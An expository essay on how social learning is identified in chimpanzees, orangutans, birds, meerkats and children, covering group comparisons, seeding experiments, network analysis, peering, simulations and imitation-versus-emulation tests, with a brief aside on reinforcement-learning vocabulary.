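# Social learning in animals and children, and what it suggests for AI

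## What social learning is and how it can be shown

Social learning is learning influenced by observing or interacting with another individual, or with something that individual has made or left behind. Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, report evidence of socially learnt traditions from all the main groups of vertebrates and, in the laboratory at least, from insects. A well-known case is termite fishing among the wild chimpanzees of Gombe National Park in Tanzania. A mother picks a flexible stem, pushes it into a termite mound, draws it out and eats the termites that cling to it. Her infant watches, handles her tools, pokes at the mound and in time fishes for termites too. Lonsdorf, Eberly and Pusey (2004), in *Sex differences in learning in chimpanzees*, followed the young of this community for four years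 to find out how they learn the skill.

The infant may have learnt from its mother, who is then its model, the individual whose behaviour a learner observes. It may instead have learnt by itself, trying one thing after another with a stem and a mound until termites came out. This is asocial learning, which means learning from one's own exploration and trial and error, without influence from others. The behaviour could also be inherited, if chimpanzees are born with a liking for pushing sticks into holes. Or it could come from maturation, the growth of strength, dexterity and brain that lets a five-year-old do what a two-year-old cannot, whatever either has seen.

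These causes usually work together. An infant that watches its mother and then practises alone for months has learnt socially, because the watching prompted or guided the practice, even if the infant worked out most of the finer movements for itself. A researcher has to show that, without the mother, the infant would have learnt the skill later, in another form or not at all.

Many researchers call socially learnt behaviour culture when it passes from one individual to the next. *Animal cultures* (Schuppli and van Schaik, 2019) uses the broadest definition, taken from Boyd and Richerson, which includes all behaviour and knowledge that animals acquire and pass on through social learning. Some scholars also require that the group punish those who deviate, that the habit improve over the generations, or that it spread through imitation or teaching. Schuppli and van Schaik reply that much of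 what people readily call human culture is neither normative nor complex, and that a broad definition allows comparison across species. Even under the broad definition, a single instance of social learning is not yet a culture. For example, a bird may learn where food is by following another bird, but if the food is short-lived, that knowledge is useless a day later.

Culture can pass from parents to their young (vertical transmission), from other adults (oblique) and among peers (horizontal). Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modelled these three routes mathematically. The balance between them differs between societies. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* reports how often each route was used in two-hour observations of individual children in southern Ethiopia. Children of the Nyangatom, herders with an age-based hierarchy, learnt from parents and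 other adults more often than children of the Koygu, who are more egalitarian hunter-gatherers. The route also affects how fast habits change. According to *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, one teacher or celebrity with many followers can bring rapid change, while a like-minded community influencing each young person tends to produce uniformity and lasting traditions.

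How the young learn is a separate question from whom they learn from. They may learn by travelling with others, being drawn to where others are active, watching closely, copying others' actions or the results, picking up rules, being taught, receiving approval or correction, or playing.

### Why resemblance proves little

Young orangutans eat almost exactly what their mothers eat, even though diets differ greatly between mothers. Whiten and Rutz cite this finding, by Jaeggi and colleagues, as an example of evidence for social learning that is weaker than it looks. A mother and her young share genes, which may include genes that affect taste. They also live among the same trees, so the young could discover the same foods unaided. Even an infant that stares at its mother's hands may just be waiting for scraps.

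The Gombe data are stronger, but they don't entirely avoid the difficulty. Daughters spent more time than sons watching their mothers fish, and they mastered the technique 27 months earlier on average, according to *Chimpanzees demonstrate individual differences in social information use*. Daughters also pushed their tools into the mound about as far as their mothers did, while sons did not. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* grants that mothers might pass on an inherited bias in how they handle objects, but finds the match in length hard to explain that way because it is missing in the sons, who watched less. That seems right, since sons inherit from their mothers too, but genes can act differently in the two sexes, and a correlation cannot rule this out.

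The direct solution is to have other parents raise the young. Experimenters have swapped eggs between the nests of great tits and blue tits living in the same woods, and the young birds foraged at heights typical of their foster parents. Few researchers could do this with wild apes or would consider it ethical, so those who study them commonly use four other methods.

### Comparing groups

In the method of exclusion, the oldest of the four, researchers look for a behaviour that is common in some populations and absent in others. They then ask whether the local environment or genes could explain the difference. If neither explanation seems likely, they infer culture. A comparison of seven chimpanzee populations by this method, based on 151 years of combined observation, produced a list of 39 cultural variants.

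Ruling out genetic and ecological causes can make social learning likely but cannot prove it, because an unmeasured feature of the habitat or an unknown genetic difference may always remain. *Behavioral Variation in Gorillas* compared five field sites and found that the further apart two sites were, the more their gorillas differed in behaviour. Distant populations also tend to differ genetically, so genes could not be ruled out. Yet two western sites far from each other were more alike in behaviour than two that were only 60 kilometres apart, which fits neither a genetic explanation nor a gradual spread from group to group.

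Neighbouring groups make for a fairer comparison because they share a habitat and exchange mates, but the resources available to each may still differ. Adjacent chimpanzee communities in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, make termite-fishing tools of different lengths. *Cultural variation between neighbouring communities of chimpanzees at Gombe, Tanzania* points out that researchers could not attribute this difference to custom without a detailed analysis of the termites and plants available to each community.

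The method of exclusion also misses a good deal of socially learnt behaviour. If two populations in similar forests each learn socially to eat the same fruit, there is no difference to find. If the fruit grows in only one of the forests, researchers attribute the difference to ecology and exclude it, although the young may have learnt about the fruit from their elders. Schuppli and van Schaik add that the count depends on how many populations researchers compare, because a habit common to two populations is not counted until somebody studies a third that lacks it. The method is therefore useful for finding behaviours that may be cultural, but it is a poor guide to how much of an animal's behaviour is cultural.

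### Seeding a technique

Experimenters can avoid searching for hidden causes by choosing which group gets which habit. Whiten, Horner and de Waal (2005), in *Conformity to cultural norms of tool use in chimpanzees*, did this with captive chimpanzees and an apparatus of two pipes, in which a blockage held back a piece of food. A chimpanzee could free the food with a stick by either lifting the blockage or poking it backwards. The experimenters trained a high-ranking female from one group to lift and a high-ranking female from another to poke, each out of sight of her companions. They then let the 16 other members of each group watch their trained female in 20-minute sessions over seven days, before giving all the chimpanzees access to the apparatus.

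Fifteen chimpanzees in each group got food, half of them within about a minute of their first access. None of the six control chimpanzees, who had no trained companion, succeeded, either in an hour alone or in four and a half hours together. The controls had much less time than the 36 hours the other groups received, but the others succeeded so quickly that this hardly matters. The two groups with trained companions also differed in technique. In the group with the lifting female, the median chimpanzee lifted in 73 per cent of its successes, while in the other group the median was zero. The difference was still there two months later.

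Shared genes or surroundings cannot easily explain this pattern, because the experimenters chose which technique each group would see. Comparing two solutions, a method researchers call the two-action test, also shows that the learners picked up something more specific than an interest in the pipes. However, several chimpanzees in the lifting group also discovered poking, presumably by themselves, so they probably did not learn everything from their models.

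A seeding experiment shows that animals can learn from one another under test conditions, but not whether they learnt their ordinary habits that way. Critics of captive research emphasise this limitation, and Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, take it seriously. They note that zoo and sanctuary apes live in safer and simpler surroundings than wild apes, and that some have lost their mothers early or spent much time with people. But they add that many wild apes have also lost their mothers or live close to people, so neither setting gives a pure sample of the species.

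Seeding also works in the wild with some species. Penndorf, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food*, offered sulphur-crested cockatoos in Sydney almonds in the shell, dyed red or blue. They trained two birds at one roost to eat red almonds and two at another to eat blue, and left a third roost without trained birds. At the two roosts with trained birds, others joined in within ten minutes. At the third roost, no bird touched the almonds for three days. On the fourth day, a young female arrived who had watched other cockatoos eat them 130 times elsewhere. She ate, others began within ten minutes, and 15 more birds had started eating the almonds by the end of the session. Across these roosts and two more that the researchers added later, 349 birds learnt to eat the almonds.

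The colours worked less well, because the birds trained on blue switched to red on the first day, and red became the favourite in all of the first three roosts. Penndorf and colleagues could not tell whether this preference was socially learnt or inborn, so they offered only blue at the start in the two further roosts. A test with two options gives clear evidence of social learning only if the animals have no strong prior preference for one of them.

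### Tracing a habit along a network

Researchers sometimes see a new habit appear and spread without an experimenter's help. They once hoped to identify social learning from the rate of spread, which would be slow at first, then fast, then slow again. Most have given up on this method because other processes can produce the same pattern. The current approach, network-based diffusion analysis, tests whether the habit spreads along social ties. Researchers record who associates with whom, or preferably who watches whom, and the order in which individuals take up the habit. They then compare how well statistical models with and without a social effect explain that order.

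*Social Network Analysis Shows Direct Evidence for Social Transmission of Tool Use* (Hobaiter, Poisot and colleagues, 2014) reports how a new kind of tool use spread among the Sonso chimpanzees of Budongo Forest in Uganda in November 2011. These chimpanzees normally use a wad of chewed leaves to soak up drinking water. At a newly flooded waterhole, the top-ranking male made a sponge from moss, which observers had not recorded in 20 years of study there. Seven others did the same within six days. Six of them had first watched another chimpanzee do it, and the seventh had re-used a discarded moss sponge.

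In the best-supported model each observation multiplied a chimpanzee's rate of learning by a fixed factor *r*, so that

rate after *n* observations = rate without any × *r*ⁿ

and the estimate of *r* was 14.9. Two observations would thus raise the rate about 220-fold. With so few learners the figure is rough, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 4.7 to 88. More persuasive is a comparison within the same data. At the same waterhole, in the same days, chimpanzees also began to re-use old leaf sponges, and there the estimated factor was 1.07, with no clear sign of a social effect. If the place alone had prompted the new behaviour, both habits should have looked alike.

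The usual objection to network evidence is that friends resemble each other for several reasons. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily* lists three: one influences the other, similar individuals seek each other's company, or shared circumstances affect both. Hobaiter and colleagues reduced the problem by recording when one animal watched another and counting only the observations made before the watcher learned the behaviour. Many studies have to rely instead on which animals spend time together. Penndorf and colleagues used records of which cockatoos foraged together and estimated that 99.9 per cent of learning events were social. Birds that forage together also find the same almonds together, but the estimate is more convincing because at one roost no bird ate the almonds until an experienced bird arrived.

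A network analysis can show that a habit spread socially without showing what the learners picked up from those they watched. Hobaiter and colleagues acknowledge this about the moss sponges. A watcher might have copied the movements or only noticed that moss holds water.

### Predicting when the young watch

The three methods so far need a difference between groups, an experiment or a lucky observation. Most of what a young ape learns, such as which of several hundred foods to eat, offers none of these. Researchers therefore study peering, which is sustained, attentive watching at close range, and ask whether it follows the pattern expected if it helps the young learn. In *Identifying social learning through peering*, Bandini, Revathe and colleagues predict that the young should peer most at the age when they acquire most skills, prefer to watch more experienced individuals, and pay special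 attention to behaviour that is rare or takes many steps. Afterwards they should practise what they saw, and over time their skill or repertoire should grow.

If confirmed, the predictions about age, models and difficulty show at most that the young seek information. Practice afterwards comes closer to showing that they learn, and a lasting gain in skill comes closer still.

Each rival explanation needs a separate test. If watching were a way of begging, it should bring in food. Slania, Gómez-Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous*, found that watching alone never did, while active begging succeeded in 68.5 per cent of cases. If being close to the mother were enough to explain why infants practise a skill, watching her should make no difference. Permana, Permana and colleagues (2025), in *Observational social learning of “know-how” and “know-what” in wild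 orangutans*, found that infants practised nest-building more in the hour after watching their mother build, but not significantly more after being close by without watching.

Even this comparison is inconclusive, since an infant already in the mood to build may be more likely to watch. The effect of watching is even harder to isolate when a skill appears months after the last observation, because practice alone or growth may have produced it. Bandini and colleagues can only recommend statistical models that estimate how much each contributed. In some species, watching may also be a sign of submission to a higher-ranking animal.

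Kalan and Tennie consider the existence of ape culture largely settled and say the debate is now about which kinds of social learning sustain it. Whiten and Rutz count at least seven methods whose results indicate that chimpanzees learn tool use socially. This agreement matters more than any single result because the methods are open to different errors. For example, a hidden genetic difference could distort a comparison of groups, but it would not affect the evidence from a technique that an experimenter introduced.

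### Artificial learners

Laland Lab's *Why is social learning important?* notes that researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence also follow this work, partly in order to build robots that imitate. Their vocabulary starts with a lone learner. For example, a simulated arm might hold a rod in front of a tube with a pellet inside. The program that controls the arm is called the agent, and it can push the rod in, tilt it or pull it back. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses one of these actions in each situation. A programmer defines a reward, a number that scores the outcome, say 1 when the pellet comes out and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts more or less at random at first, and the training procedure changes the policy so that actions that led to reward become more probable. An arm trained this way is comparable to an infant chimpanzee alone at a termite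 mound. If the training also uses recordings of a skilled operator, or if a second, competent arm works within view, the learning has a social source. An engineer can start two identical copies of the agent in identical surroundings and give only one of them a demonstrator, a comparison that researchers cannot make with the chimpanzees at Gombe.

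## How following and watching others guide young animals

Other animals can affect what a young one learns even if it doesn't copy them. Suppose an infant orangutan follows its mother to a fruiting tree. She settles on one branch, bites open a fruit, eats the flesh and spits out the seeds.

An infant comes across a fruit tree because it followed its mother there. Coming into contact with places and objects by travelling with others is called exposure. Exposure brings the infant to food, but the tree also has leaves, bark and ants, and exposure does not draw the infant's attention to the fruit in particular.

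The mother's feeding may then attract the infant to her branch, which is local enhancement, or to the kind of fruit she is eating, which is stimulus enhancement. The next day, local enhancement would lead the infant back to the same branch, even if no fruit were left on it, while stimulus enhancement would lead it to pick the same kind of fruit from another tree. Either way, it would still have to find out how to open the fruit.

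Her company may also make the infant more willing to handle and taste things in general. This is social facilitation, which *Predator or provider?* describes as a change in behaviour that the mere presence of others can cause. The infant learns nothing about the fruit from her presence alone, but an infant that handles more things will probably find more food.

Finally, the infant may move in close and peer. It must be this close to see that the teeth go in first and the seeds come out last. Bandini and colleagues call these kinds of information know-where, know-what and know-how. They link know-where to local enhancement and know-what to stimulus enhancement, while know-how may require some form of imitation. But an infant that peers may still learn only that the fruit is edible.

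Not all researchers distinguish these mechanisms in the same way. In the simulation in *The evolution of social learning mechanisms and cultural phenomena in group foragers*, local enhancement arises as soon as the animals move in groups, so it is nearly the same as exposure.

Following others can benefit a young animal before it has learnt anything. Brumm and Teschke (2012), in *Juvenile Galápagos Pelicans Increase Their Foraging Success by Copying Adult Behaviour*, watched brown pelicans, which fly about nine metres above the sea and plunge in bill first when they see a fish. Juveniles made a catch in 33 per cent of attempts when diving on their own, and in 57 per cent when they flew close behind an adult and dived within a second of it. At five of the six sites every juvenile dived both ways, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because better fishers followed adults more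 often. The adults had most likely chosen better spots. Brumm and Teschke suggest that juveniles eventually learn to recognise such spots, but they spent no more than two hours at each site. Testing this would require following the same young birds for longer to see whether their solo dives improved.

Enhancement is easier to study with an apparatus. In *Identification of Learning Mechanisms in a Wild Meerkat Population*, Hoppitt, Samson and colleagues (2012) gave groups of meerkats two identical boxes of food, 30 centimetres apart. Each box had a black flap on one side and a white tube on the other. A meerkat that had just seen another at one of the flaps was especially likely to try that flap, but showed no such preference for the identical flap on the other box. The attraction was therefore to the place rather than the kind of object, and its strength halved about every 20 seconds.

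Even such a brief attraction can have lasting effects, because it brings the animal to a box where its own efforts may earn food. Meerkats that had seen others succeed were also less likely to give up. But Hoppitt and colleagues found little sign that watching helped them get into the box faster once they had started. They got faster through their own earlier attempts, including failed ones.

### A simulated childhood

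Such influences could add up to a great deal over a childhood, but nobody would deprive wild orangutans of company to measure the effect. In *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials*, Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues (2025) instead simulated this deprivation on a computer, drawing on 22,547 hours of observation of 132 wild orangutans at Suaq Balimbing in Sumatra. The orangutans there eat 262 foods, counting a plant's leaves and fruit separately, and an adult's diet includes an estimated 248 of them.

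A simulated orangutan begins life knowing none of these foods. Each day it visits about 27 feeding patches, the average for a wild mother. Each patch contains one food, and common foods come up more often than rare ones. If the animal knows the food, it eats. If not, the program goes through three steps:

1. It puts the animal in one of four social states: alone, at a distance from another orangutan (10 to 50 metres), close to one (within 10 metres), or peering at one. The probabilities change with age. A six-year-old in company is close to another orangutan 84 per cent of the time, a fourteen-year-old only about a quarter of the time.
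2. It decides at random whether the animal explores the food, which in the wild means handling it repeatedly and often pulling it apart. The probability depends on age and social state. It is higher close to another orangutan than at a distance.
3. It adds the food to the animal's diet after enough explorations. One is enough for a food that orangutans eat whole, while a food that requires a tool takes four.

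Howard-Spink and colleagues group local enhancement, stimulus enhancement and social facilitation as "enhancement" because all three depend on being close to another animal. The simulation cannot distinguish between them.

The evidence for the effect of peering comes from 14 young wild animals. In the hour before peering at a food, they had explored it in 33.5 per cent of cases. In cases where they had not, they explored it in the hour afterwards 67.7 per cent of the time. Watching may not account for the whole difference, because an infant may watch when it is already interested, as with nest-building, and may have had little chance to explore the food before its mother reached it.

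By the age of fifteen, a simulated orangutan has visited about 148,000 patches, so one might expect it to learn every food sooner or later. The rare foods are the difficulty. If one exploration is enough and the animal explores with a constant probability *p* at each encounter, then

probability that the food is still unknown after *n* encounters = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A food found in one patch out of a thousand comes up about 89 times in an infant's first nine years. With a hypothetical *p* of 5 per cent, the animal would have a 1 per cent chance of still not knowing the food at age nine. With a *p* of 1 per cent, the chance would be 41 per cent. If a food comes up thousands of times, the animal would almost certainly learn it at either value of *p*. Company therefore matters most for foods an infant rarely encounters.

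Howard-Spink and colleagues ran the simulation 250 times under each of three conditions: with all the social routes, without peering, and without either peering or closeness to others. They counted a diet as adult-like if it had at least 223 foods. They set this threshold at 90 per cent of the adult estimate because wild adults' diets differ and adults learn a few foods late. The young at Suaq become independent by age nine at the latest, and females first give birth at about fifteen.

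| Routes available | Average number of foods known at nine | Share with an adult-like diet by fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, enhancement and peering | 224 | 78.4% |
| Exposure and enhancement | 213 | 1.6% |
| Exposure only | 152 | 0% |

Without peering, the animals thus knew 11 fewer foods at age nine, and without enhancement as well, they knew 72 fewer. The steep fall in the share of animals reaching the threshold, from 78.4 to 1.6 per cent, is largely a result of where the threshold lies. At age fifteen, the animals with all routes knew 226 foods on average, just above the threshold of 223. Those without peering knew 12 fewer, so their average was nine below it. The individual results must also have been tightly bunched. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about four foods, both percentages would come out roughly as reported. On the same curve, more than four-fifths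 of the animals without peering would have passed a threshold of 210.

The Max Planck Society's press release *Orangutans can’t master their complex diets without cultural knowledge* (2025) restates the result, saying that without peering the animals reached only 85 per cent of the full wild diet. That is a fair description, but even the animals with every social route available reached only about 91 per cent.

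The loss of 72 foods is a much stronger result, and it does not depend on a threshold. It suggests that being near others who are feeding broadens a diet far more than watching them closely does. This assumes that being near others causes infants to explore more. Wild infants do explore more when they are near others, but that may be because they are near others at the times and places that suit exploring.

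The simulation probably understates how much peering helps with difficult foods. Peering only made the simulated animals more likely to explore. They could not learn how to open a fruit by peering, and they did not peer more at foods that take many steps to prepare, although wild immatures do. Howard-Spink and colleagues had too little data to include either effect.

The simulation also never removed exposure. The press release calls the animals in the most deprived condition "socially-isolated", but they still visited as many patches a day as a wild mother, and every patch held something that adults eat. A real orphan would have to find the patches and avoid the poisonous plants. Wild infants are almost never without their mothers, so there were no data to estimate how an infant would manage alone. Howard-Spink and colleagues expect that its diet would be much smaller, which seems likely,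 but the simulation cannot show how much of the diet depends on exposure.

The simulation may underestimate how much an orangutan could learn alone, because the simulated animals did not explore more when they knew too few foods. Hunger might well drive a real orangutan to do so. Some rehabilitated orangutans do explore more after their release, at the risk of eating something toxic. The claim that no orangutan could learn the whole diet alone therefore holds only if hunger would not lead it to explore enough to learn the rest.

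The researchers checked the simulation against development in the wild. With all routes available, the simulated animals that acquired an adult-like diet did so at an average age of 7.5 years, close to the age of about eight at which wild young become independent. The match is encouraging, but the wild average comes from only eight orangutans. The comparison is also not wholly independent, because the researchers had used the ages at which wild young first ate certain foods to estimate how many explorations a food requires.

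### What young chimpanzees watch

Slania and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees peer at others in the pattern expected of learners. They observed 28 chimpanzees of the Sonso community in Budongo, 17 of them immature, and recorded 358 cases of peering in about 1,100 hours. Peering at feeding peaked at about five and a half years of age and had stopped by adulthood. For the same amount of time spent near a feeding companion, the chimpanzees peered more if the food was rare or took many steps to process.

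This is the expected pattern, but rare foods may also attract peering because they are new or, in some cases, especially desirable. Meat attracted 3.4 cases of peering per hour of opportunity, compared with 1.0 for food in general.

The Sonso chimpanzees use no stick tools, and the young mostly watched ordinary feeding and grooming. In all, the chimpanzees peered at 69 different behaviours. Slania and colleagues regard all 69 as possible parts of the community's culture and contrast them with the list of 39 variants found by comparing populations. But that list left out behaviours that all the populations shared, and chimpanzees everywhere groom one another. A young chimpanzee that watches grooming may be learning a local style, or it may be learning nothing.

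Chimpanzees at Budongo probably do not peer to beg, since watching alone never brought them food. Slania and colleagues also tested whether peering signals submission or a wish to join in grooming. High-ranking animals did not clearly receive more peering, as they would if it signalled submission. Adults peered nine times at a higher-ranking animal and six times at a lower-ranking one, although 15 cases are too few to rule out a modest preference. The evidence on grooming is less clear. About a third of the peering at grooming led to the watcher and the watched animal grooming each other, so a chimpanzee that watches may sometimes be asking to join in.

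The chimpanzees of Taï National Park in Côte d'Ivoire have more techniques to learn, including cracking nuts with stones and using sticks to get at insects and honey. In *Social tolerance and role model diversity increase tool use learning opportunities*, Nodé-Langlois, Rolland and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,343 cases of peering by 35 chimpanzees under the age of ten. Foraging accounted for 92 per cent of these cases. The young peered three times as often when their mothers extracted food with tools as when the food needed no extraction. Slania and colleagues calculate that the young peered about 1.25 times an hour at Taï and about 0.52 times an hour at Budongo.

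At Taï, peering sometimes brought food, about a third as often as open begging did. A chimpanzee that both peered and begged was more likely to get food than one that only begged. Hunger is therefore harder to rule out as a motive for peering there than at Budongo.

The best evidence that young animals watch others in order to learn comes from what they do after failing. A young chimpanzee had an estimated 50 per cent chance of peering at another within ten minutes of failing to extract food, compared with 20 per cent after succeeding. This is what we would expect if the young watched others to solve problems they could not solve alone. But an animal that has failed is also still hungry, and may be looking for another that has food.

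In a more direct test, Nodé-Langlois and colleagues expected young chimpanzees to pick up a tool sooner after peering than after begging, but they found no difference. They suggest that hunger also prompts the young to handle tools. Peering may still be useful, since a skill that takes years to master may not improve within minutes, but the link between watching and skill remains unproven at Taï.

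### From mothers to other companions

Young apes at first watch mainly their mothers. At Budongo, young chimpanzees watched their mothers most often until they were about 5.8 years old, when they began to watch unrelated chimpanzees more. Mothers received much of this early attention because they were constantly nearby. When Slania and colleagues adjusted for how long each companion was nearby, the change came at about 3.2 years.

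At Taï, infant chimpanzees directed over 80 per cent of their peering at their mothers in the first year and less than 20 per cent after the ninth. In larger parties, the young peered more at other chimpanzees when the food was easy to get. Party size made less difference when the food had to be extracted, and the young kept watching their mothers. A mother lets her young come close and take food or tools from her, which may make her the best companion for a difficult task.

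Five- and six-year-olds at Taï watched about 12 individuals besides their mothers in 60 hours of observation. They preferred to watch older animals and those they spent more time within a metre of. Nodé-Langlois and colleagues take the second preference as evidence that tolerance helps the young learn. That is plausible but somewhat circular, because a young animal has to be close to another to peer at it.

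Orangutans have fewer companions to choose from, but they also shift their attention away from their mothers. Permana and colleagues found that young orangutans increasingly watched individuals other than their mothers build nests, although their opportunities to do so changed little after about age two. Adult males begin learning from others again when they move to a new area. According to Bandini and colleagues, they peer selectively at residents, who are more likely to know the local foods.

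How much young animals watch others also depends on which animals are around them. *The development of social attention in orangutans* (Kukofka, Young and colleagues, 2024) compared wild and zoo-housed Sumatran orangutans, using more than 3,000 cases of peering by 65 individuals. The zoo orangutans have less to learn because keepers give them food that is easy to process. Yet their young peered more than wild ones, and more often at animals other than their mothers, even after accounting for time spent near others. Both groups preferred to peer at difficult and rare foods. How often young animals peer is therefore a poor measure of how much they have to learn, but what they choose to watch may still show what they find difficult.

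### When parents leave early

A young great tit has little time to learn from its parents. They feed it for 10 to 32 days after it leaves the nest, and then it must find its own food. Wild, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2025), in *Siblings and nonparental adults provide alternative pathways to cultural inheritance*, tested whom the young learn from, using puzzle boxes with a sliding door. A bird could push the door left or right to reach a mealworm. The boxes identified each bird by an electronic tag, and the researchers set them to let each adult that knew the puzzle open the door on only one side. Some pairs of parents knew the same side, some knew opposite sides, and others did not know the puzzle.

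Of 229 young birds that left the nest, 53 learnt to open the door. Those whose parents had opened it often during the weeks of care were much more likely to learn, although the size of this effect is very uncertain. Parents could also scrounge worms by slipping in after another bird had opened the door, but this did not help their young to learn. Scrounging parents also bring their young to the box, so local enhancement (being drawn to a place where others are active) seems insufficient on its own to explain the learning. The young probably benefited from seeing the door opened.

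But the young birds learnt more often from siblings and other adults than from their parents. Wild and colleagues used network-based diffusion analysis to estimate how the skill spread, and attributed 42.1 per cent of learning events to siblings, 37.8 per cent to adults other than the parents and 19.8 per cent to parents. Hardly any young bird seems to have solved the puzzle without help. The first in a brood to learn usually did so from an unrelated adult, with an estimated probability of 74.6 per cent, against 23.6 per cent for a parent. Those that learnt later had a 93.9 per cent probability of having learnt from a sibling.

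Siblings are the same age and feed in the same places, so they might begin to open the door at about the same time without learning from one another. Age is an unlikely explanation, however, because the researchers found no sign of learning from unrelated juveniles. The share of learning that came from parents rather than others is less certain, because the researchers could not calculate an upper limit for it.

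Parents thus affected whether their young learnt the puzzle, but much of the learning took place around other birds. Wild and colleagues suggest that the young become familiar with the movement while they depend on their parents and master it later, among siblings and other adults. The young birds' choice of side fits this account. On their first day of opening the door, they tended to choose the side that other birds had used in the previous five minutes, rather than follow their parents' side. As they gained experience, they relied more on what had worked for them before.

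These results also affect how we can interpret the experiments in which researchers swapped eggs between great tits and blue tits. The young could have learnt where to forage by copying other birds of the foster species after leaving the family, rather than from their foster parents.

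## Copying results, copying actions and copying needless steps

A young great tit that watches a sibling open a sliding door could learn two things. It may learn that the door slides and hides food, and then open the door in its own way. This is emulation, which means reproducing another's result by one's own actions. Or it may learn the movement, for example hooking its bill over the edge and pushing left. Reproducing the form of another's actions in this way is called imitation.

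An emulator can adjust its method to a stiffer door, but it has to understand how the door works. An imitator that copies closely enough doesn't need to understand the door, so imitation can pass on techniques whose workings are hidden.

A learner that copies an action and one that copies only its result can both open a door, so success alone does not show which kind of copying took place. The two-action test, which Whiten, Horner and de Waal used to compare lifting and poking in chimpanzees, only partly solves this problem. If the two methods are lifting a door and sliding it aside, the door moves differently in each, so a learner might reproduce the door's movement without having noticed what the demonstrator's hand did.

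The ghost condition therefore removes the demonstrator. The door rises or slides with no one visibly moving it, for example because a hidden experimenter pulls a line. If learners still match the door's movement, they can do so without seeing anyone act. Children as young as 17 months learn from such displays, according to *The Ghosts in the Computer*.

Results from apes are less consistent. *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* describes a test with a door that opened in either of two directions. After seeing the door move by itself, two-year-old children moved it the same way, while great apes opened it but did not match the direction. In another experiment by Hopper and colleagues, chimpanzees learnt to lift or poke for food only if they had watched a trained chimpanzee do it. A later experiment by the same group found some copying from a ghost display,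 though less than from a live demonstrator.

An animal may fail to learn from a ghost display for reasons other than needing to see actions, so failure does not show that it is an imitator. The display also gives no clue to what a demonstrator is trying to do, and the animal often watches without company, which may help keep an ape interested. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* suggests both as reasons for the conflicting results. In its test, a person was present but produced the result in a way the chimpanzees would not use. The person poured water from a bottle into a narrow tube until a peanut at the bottom floated up. Some chimpanzees that watched this carried water to the tube in their mouths and spat it in. Copying the pouring could not explain this, so it is good evidence of emulation.

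### An opaque box and a clear one

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) asked whether learners choose between emulation and imitation depending on how much they can see. They tested 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, using two boxes built the same way, one opaque and one clear.

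A human demonstrator first struck and moved a bolt on top of the box, uncovering a hole, and pushed a metal rod into the hole, where it hit a barrier and had no effect. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front, inserted the rod there and drew out a piece of food. Chimpanzees could see the barrier stop the rod in the clear box but not in the opaque one. In both boxes the food was wrapped and lay in a dark tube, so the chimpanzees could not see it and simply aim for it.

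Each chimpanzee watched three demonstrations before its first attempt and one more before each of the next two. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated the procedure with the other box. Six chimpanzees started with the opaque box and six with the clear one.

Horner and Whiten then tested 16 Scottish nursery children, aged about three and a half to nearly five, with a sticker as the reward. Because children in a pilot study had said the game was about copying, the demonstrator in the main experiment told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, while a hidden camera recorded them. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

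| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees that started with the opaque box largely dropped the useless step once they could see inside. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole from the beginning and still did with the opaque box, presumably because they remembered how it worked. The children behaved much the same with both boxes. A learner that put the rod once into each hole would score 50 per cent, so the typical child used the useless hole more often than the useful one.

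Only six chimpanzees experienced each order, but two further tests support the interpretation that they understood what they saw. In one, they chose between two rakes, only one of which could touch the food, and were correct in a median of 80 per cent of trials. In the other, a transparent barrier blocked one of two rakes, and the median was 75 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent in both tests.

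In *Two-year-old children copy more reliably and more often than nonhuman great apes*, Tennie, Greve and colleagues (2010) doubt that the chimpanzees with the opaque box were imitating. Chimpanzees put sticks into holes even without a demonstration, so these chimpanzees may have learnt only where the stick went. With the clear box, they could then see that one of those places was useless.

The door offers better evidence, because Horner and Whiten built a two-action test into it. Chimpanzees that saw the demonstrator lift the door lifted it in a median of 96 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for those that saw it slide. Emulation can explain this difference because the door moved differently in the two demonstrations, but learning about places cannot, because the door was the same. The chimpanzees showed no sign of matching how the demonstrator moved the bolt on top, which was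 either pushed or dragged, and most found a gap that let them leave it in place. The children matched the demonstrated method almost perfectly on both bolt and door. So the chimpanzees used what they could see of cause and effect to decide which parts of a demonstration to follow, but they need not have copied any of the demonstrator's body movements.

### Eight more boxes

A single apparatus may suit one species or one kind of copying. Tennie and colleagues therefore used eight puzzle boxes for each species, and each box opened in two ways. They tested 36 apes of four species at Leipzig Zoo and 74 two-year-old children. Depending on the condition, the learner saw a full demonstration, a failed attempt, a box that was already open, or nothing.

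Some methods come more naturally than others, so a simple count of matches would mislead. Suppose that a proportion *p* of learners without a demonstration use a certain method. A learner who saw that method scored

1 − *p* for using it, and −*p* for using the other

If the demonstration has no influence, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0. A learner scores higher for matching an unusual method than for matching one that most learners would have used anyway.

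After full demonstrations, the children scored above zero and opened more boxes than without a demonstration. The apes did neither on their first attempts. They showed some copying only when Tennie and colleagues averaged over repeated trials.

The comparison isn't entirely even. The children watched a human adult who encouraged them to look, while the apes watched another ape from a neighbouring cage. The apes were also almost fifteen years old on average, and chimpanzees at Budongo stop peering at feeding companions by adulthood. But Tennie and colleagues found no effect of age on matching, and the difference between the apes and the children was large.

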